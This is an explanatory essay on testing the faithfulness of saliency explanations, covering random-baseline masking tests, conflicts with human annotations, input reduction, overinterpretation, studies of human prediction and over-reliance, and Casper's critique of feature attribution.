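Faithfulness scores can also rise without anyone trying to raise them. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one collection of reviews and tested it on others. They expected the explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness often improved.

The table shows one case, a model trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLift is a saliency method that compares the network's activity on a text with its activity on a blank input. Comprehensiveness runs from 0 to 1.

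| Test data | Model's F1 | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's score rises on both kinds of film review, but the score for random words rises by the same amount. Hiding any words probably affects the model's predictions more when the text is unfamiliar.

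A method's sufficiency score (higher is better) can be higher on one dataset than another even though its advantage over random words is smaller. For the same model, selections based on attention multiplied by its gradient scored 0.32 on Yelp and 0.45 on film-review sentences. Random words scored 0.23 and 0.41, so the method's advantage fell from 0.09 to 0.04.

For a model trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, masking random words gave a comprehensiveness of 0.27. Attention scored 0.22, DeepLift 0.25 and gradient times input 0.27, so none of the three scored higher than random masking. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on new text only if it scores above random selection on that text. A random baseline from the original test data may be too low for this comparison.

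### Agreement with human marks

Agreement with passages that people marked measures plausibility, and it can conflict with the result of a masking test, as two datasets from DeYoung and colleagues show:

| Dataset | Words ranked by | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 |
| Clinical trials | Random | 0.014 | −0.001 |
| Commonsense questions | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 |
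| Commonsense questions | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 |

On the clinical trials, attention agreed with the human marks far better than a random ranking did, but masking its top words had no more effect than masking random ones. On the commonsense questions, LIME agreed with people slightly less than chance would, yet masking its top words had three times the effect of masking random words. Choosing a method by its agreement with people would therefore have led to the wrong choice for the commonsense model.

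An explanation's agreement with human annotations is most misleading as a test of faithfulness when the model is flawed. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" because of a watermark, and annotators have outlined the dog. A faithful explanation selects the watermark and gets an overlap score of 0, while an unfaithful one that selects the dog gets a perfect score and hides the flaw.

Tuning a method to match human marks can make its selections less faithful. Clark and colleagues warn that a method tuned to highlight the lesions annotated by doctors may miss features that the doctors didn't know about, even when the model uses them. Human marks can help find flaws in the model if another test has shown that the selection is faithful, because a poor match then suggests that the model uses evidence a person wouldn't.

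### A checklist

1. Record the model, the output explained, the length of the selection and the method of masking.
2. Mask the selection, then everything else, and compare both results with those for many random selections of the same length and shape.
3. Repeat the comparison with a second stand-in value. For a new model, include randomly masked inputs in its training.
4. Randomise the model's weights and confirm that the selections change.
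5. Plant an informative cue and an equally visible uninformative one, confirm that the model uses only the first, and check that the method ranks it higher.
6. Use ROAR only to compare methods across a dataset, and include random patches in the comparison.
7. Repeat the random comparison on text from each new source.
8. Report agreement with human marks separately, as a measure of plausibility.

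## Reading a selection and acting on it

A selection can pass every test on the checklist and still mislead a reader who infers too much from it. The risk depends on how the reader uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three uses: disputing a decision, debugging a model, and deciding whether to follow the model's advice.

### Disputing a decision

Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and the explanation selects the applicant's income and existing debt. The model still rejects the application when every other field is masked, but approves it when only these two are masked. The applicant can conclude that her income and debt were enough for a rejection under this masking, and that the rejection depended on at least one of them. If the bank recorded her income incorrectly, she has good grounds for an appeal.

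If an explanation for a refusal selects only the applicant's income and debt, she can't conclude that her postcode played no part. The model might have approved the same income and debt with a postcode from a wealthier area, and a test that replaces her postcode with one stand-in value wouldn't reveal this. To find out, someone has to change the postcode and run the model again, and the result applies only to the new postcodes tried on this application.

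According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a user can object that the model wrongly ignored something, or that the highlighted text should have led to a different outcome. The first objection is risky because an unselected word may have been redundant rather than ignored, like "brilliant" when "superb" is already enough for the prediction. The second is safer, but a loan applicant who raises it has to guess which rule she is disputing, because the selection doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the size of her debt or on its ratio to her income. An auditor could find out by varying her debt and income separately.

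### Debugging a model

Developers can do more with a selection because they can rerun the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest using the selection to separate errors where the model relied on the wrong part of the input from errors where it relied on the right part but still made the wrong prediction. The fix depends on the kind of error. If a film-review classifier relies on the director's name, the developer could add training reviews in which that name appears with both labels. If it treats "not bad" as negative, more examples of negation might help.

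A selection alone often doesn't show which kind of error occurred. Suppose the classifier labels "The acting is not bad" as negative and the selection is "bad". The model may have ignored "not", or it may have counted "not" as further criticism. Hiding "not" can help distinguish these cases, because the probability of "negative" should stay the same in the first and fall in the second. A sensible selection can also conceal a bad cue, as "disappointed" concealed "Iran" in the earlier example.

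One selection also describes only one error. Before changing the training data, a developer should collect selections for many errors, look for a recurring cue, and edit that cue in the full inputs to check whether the predictions change.

### Deciding whether to rely on advice

Someone who takes advice from a model usually doesn't know the right answer and often can't rerun the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that she can adjust her trust by comparing the selection with what she thinks the model should use. This works better for lowering trust than for raising it. If a model recommends rejecting a manuscript and a faithful selection consists of commas, an editor has a good reason to disregard the recommendation. If the selection is the description of the methods, she learns that the model used relevant text, but the model may have used it badly.

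The comparison is worthless if the developer has tuned the selections to look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that whoever gives an explanation may want to persuade, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. They therefore regard pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue. The editor can best use the selection as a guide to where to look. She can read the methods, judge them herself, and then compare her judgement with the model's.

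### Words that mean nothing to a reader

A faithful selection may look like nonsense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure they call input reduction. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, recalculating the importance of the remaining words each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same.

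In one example, a passage describes how Tesla used Astor's investment to fund his experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Given the same passage but only the word "did" from the question, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Feng and colleagues also tried removing words other than the least important one. This shortened questions about passages and questions about images to an average of 2.3 words each, and the second sentence of a sentence pair to 1.5. They then gave people 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. The table shows how well people did with the original and the reduced text. The first row is an F1 score, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

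| Task | Original text | Reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Sentence pairs, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 |

People did much worse on most tasks with the reduced texts, but barely worse on neutral pairs, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer when a sentence is missing most of its words. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one with the same number of words removed at random, they had almost no preference, except a modest one on questions about images.

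One reading is that the fault was in the models, which had never learned to use the whole question. The best evidence comes from the first step of a reduction, when the text is still nearly complete. For a passage about where two American football teams trained, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" "Broncos" was ranked as the least important word, and removing it barely changed the model's confidence. But without the name, a person can't tell which team the question is about. Feng and colleagues argue that a saliency method that leaves "Broncos" unmarked describes the model correctly. A further test would be to replace "Broncos" with the other team's name. If the answer stayed the same, that would show that the model wasn't using the name even in an ordinary question.

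The other reading is that the nonsense comes from the masking. The models had never trained on one-word questions, so their confidence in the answers may say little about how they treat whole ones. Feng and colleagues themselves attribute much of the effect to overconfidence on inputs of this kind. They continued training the models to maximise

Σ log f(y given x) + λ Σ H(f(· given x̃)),

where x is an ordinary input with label y, x̃ is a reduced input, H is entropy, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards uncertainty about fragments. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than one percentage point, but the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Some of the nonsense therefore came from behaviour on fragments that the models didn't need for ordinary questions. The remedy was only partial, since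 sentence pairs still shrank to 2.2 words.

### Pixels that nobody can recognise

Carter, Jain and colleagues found the same behaviour in image classifiers (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, 2020). For each small photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset, they used the backward search for sufficient input subsets to choose which 5% of the pixels to keep, and blanked out the rest. The table gives the percentage of test images that three networks classified correctly. The last two columns are for new networks trained on the 5% subsets.

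| Network | Full images | Chosen 5% | Random 5% | New network, chosen 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks were on average slightly more confident about the chosen pixels than about the full images. Four people who saw the same kind of subset for 100 images got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

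Carter and colleagues take the new networks' accuracy as proof that the subsets contain real statistical patterns from the dataset, so the original networks' confidence can't just be an error on strange inputs. I don't think the experiment proves this. The search kept whichever pixels preserved the original network's prediction, so the positions of those pixels could reveal that prediction to a new network, as with the one-pixel digits. An evaluator trained on random masks would be a better check.

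Another result fits both readings. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy, trained from a different random start, classified the same subsets with only 25.8% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that different networks rely on different patterns. But a search that exploits one network's odd reactions to blank pixels would give the same result.

Their evidence from errors points more strongly to a real fault. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images and should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. Training with a random 20% of the pixels hidden produced larger subsets and raised accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images by 5 to 6 percentage points. This suggests that the nonsensical subsets are related to poor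 performance on real images, though hiding pixels in training also makes masked images more familiar to the networks.

A strange pattern can come from the search method rather than the network. The subsets for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge of the image, and Carter and colleagues traced this to how their search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels.

On ImageNet's larger photographs, some subsets were easier to interpret. For a pizza, the network needed mostly the plate and the table. For a giant panda, the subset included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky. These selections suggest specific faults. A developer can test for them without masking, by photographing bamboo with no panda or a traffic light against a wall. When a selection looks like nonsense, developers should run such a test before they blame the model or dismiss the explanation.

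### Predicting what the model will do

If highlights help people understand a model, they should help people predict its decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and heat maps of known accuracy. Each person saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley. The rest of the line was random movement of similar size. The heat map either marked that stretch exactly or was shifted to one side, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch.

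After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the AI's decision on 20 new lines. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the right place | People | Average correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than at 100% (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). The difference between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. A small loss of faithfulness may therefore do little harm, but a larger one makes the heat map almost useless.

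Even with perfect heat maps, many people did little better than guessing. Only 14 of 51 could name the pattern the AI used, and some who predicted well described the wrong one. The heat maps showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley meant the other.

This task was artificial and used no real model, which had the advantage that nobody could succeed by recognising a familiar object. Earlier experiments used photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a series with 1,150 participants, first reported in 2021, in which people learned to predict a classifier's output from saliency maps. It reports that maps computed without the classifier made people's predictions worse than no map at all. Baer and colleagues add in their review that, across the image tasks in this research, more faithful maps didn't reliably lead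 to better predictions.

The experiment with wavy lines also gives a reason to distrust surveys, because people's ratings of the explanations were related to their prediction accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct. Naveed and colleagues found that people preferred written explanations, but that finding is based on ratings, so it doesn't show which form would have helped people predict the fake-review detector's decisions.

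### A benchmark without human readers

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su et al., 2023) uses GPT-4 instead of people to predict a model's answers, because studies with people are slow and expensive. The benchmark contains yes-or-no questions on 12 subjects, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 received ten questions, each with the probability that a smaller language model would answer "yes", and then predicted that probability for a new question. In some versions, each of the ten examples also had an explanation, such as a list of the 25 words with the highest saliency scores. The new question had no explanation, because one could have revealed the answer.

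Lists of words ranked by attention or integrated gradients didn't help GPT-4. Its error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other without explanations. The scores were the same with the attention lists, and 0.10 and 0.09 with the integrated gradients lists. Written explanations and pairs of contrasting questions didn't reliably help either.

GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When it was given a rough description of the simple rule an artificial model followed, its error fell from 0.54 to 0.30. Ten people who each spent 40 hours on a sample of the questions got broadly the same results as GPT-4, except that saliency lists did help them with the hiring decisions.

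ALMANACS tests selections for more than they are meant to provide. A list of words that mattered to one answer doesn't show how they mattered, or what the model would do with different words. The two models were also small and old by current standards. The result is still a reason for caution about trying to learn a model's general behaviour by reading selections one at a time.

### Making decisions together with a model

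In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether highlights improve decisions. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied a verdict, sometimes with highlights, written reasoning or both. The researchers chose the cases so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time. In each cell, the first number is for tutors and the second for the other participants.

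| Help provided | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Verdict | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Verdict and highlights | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Verdict and reasoning | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| All three | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

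Highlights nearly doubled the time per case without significantly improving accuracy, and every group did worse than GPT-4 alone. Most of the over-reliance came from the verdict itself. Written reasoning increased it further, but highlights had no significant effect. People made many mistakes on these cases even without help, so the second column must be compared with its first row to measure over-reliance.

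GPT-4 generated these highlights itself, and nobody tested whether they were faithful. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to highlighted text, but not how much a faithful selection could help them.

Other studies have found conflicting results on over-reliance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and others (2021) with more than 1,500 people, in which those who received an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendations, even wrong ones. But *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that people agreed with an AI less after seeing which features had mattered most, though only 29 people received that kind of explanation.

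Explanations can also improve decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a significant gain in accuracy when people assessed 50 medical images using advice that came with explanations. The gain remained after allowing for the participants' experience, computer skills and speed.

But better decisions don't prove that people learned anything about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on detecting deception, in which LIME's highlights improved people's decisions, and so did random ones. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. A study of highlights therefore needs a group that sees random ones, just as a masking test needs random selections.

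### Misreadings caused by the display

Shading words by their scores suggests that each word contributes separately and that the contributions add up. Feng and colleagues warn that this is wrong for most neural networks. In one of their questions, "advertisement" was the most important word, but it became the least important after they removed a single word that had seemed unimportant. A reader of the first heat map would have no reason to expect this.

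Highlights can also fail to show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. When asked what pattern the AI used, some people in Baer and colleagues' experiment described only where the coloured areas were. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 highlighted the parts that met the standard for good praise. If it judged the praise ineffective, the highlights marked evidence against that verdict, and a reader who took them as support for it would have misunderstood them.

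A caption could prevent some of these errors. For the "superb" review, it might read: "The model is 95% confident that this review is positive. It is still 95% confident when only the highlighted words are visible, but only 30% confident when they are hidden. Other words may also have mattered." Researchers still need to test whether people would understand such a caption and act on it.

### Are selections any use for finding faults?

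Casper argued in 2023 that attributing decisions to input features isn't very useful in practice. A saliency map covers one input, so it can't support conclusions about very different inputs. He also suspected that developers could learn as much by looking through test examples and noting which features go with which behaviour. He knew of no study that had compared the two approaches.

Casper and others (2023) planted faults in image classifiers by training them to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch added to a picture, and tested whether 16 saliency methods could locate it. They measured the average difference between each method's map and a correct map, which had a value of 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except one, a simple method from a decade earlier, nearly always did worse than a blank map of zeros.

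The measure can give a poor score to methods that would produce a good selection. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the trigger covers 100. A blank map is wrong by 1 on each trigger pixel, for a total error of 100. A map that scores every trigger pixel at 1 and every other pixel at 0.05 has a total error of 495, even though its 100 highest-scoring pixels are exactly the trigger. Casper accepts that a map doesn't have to match the whole trigger to alert a person to it. He adds that the blank map is still easy to beat, because a map that marked one trigger pixel and nothing else would have a lower error.

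The obvious reply to Casper is to point to faults that selections have exposed, but these cases vary in strength:

- **The photographer's watermark:** The saliency map is weak evidence by itself, as Clark and colleagues' experiment showed. The case is convincing because Lapuschkin and others also edited the pictures. Removing the mark from a horse picture, or adding it to a picture of a car, changed the classifier's output.
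- **Rulers in pictures of skin:** Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which doctors had placed beside suspicious marks. This is a good example of a shortcut, but their account doesn't say that a selection revealed it.
- **Bamboo, plates and sky:** The selections suggested these faults, but Carter and colleagues didn't confirm them with new photographs.
- **Sex in census records:** Wäldchen and colleagues had built this discrimination in, and their selections revealed it only when training included an adversary.
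- **The faulty phones:** Jacovi and Goldberg reran the model with single headline words restored, so this is strong evidence, but about one article.

Casper himself names an exception. Ziegler and others (2022) showed people which words had most influenced a language classifier, and this helped them rewrite texts so that the classifier made mistakes. Anyone could verify these mistakes by running the classifier on the new texts. But the work took a lot of human effort and found only mistakes on texts close to the ones people started from.

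In the convincing cases, the selection suggested what to change, and the proof came from rerunning the model. Casper is right that a developer might have had the same idea from looking through test examples. Selections are more likely to be worth the effort when nobody would think to look for the cue, such as a small mark in the corner of a photograph.
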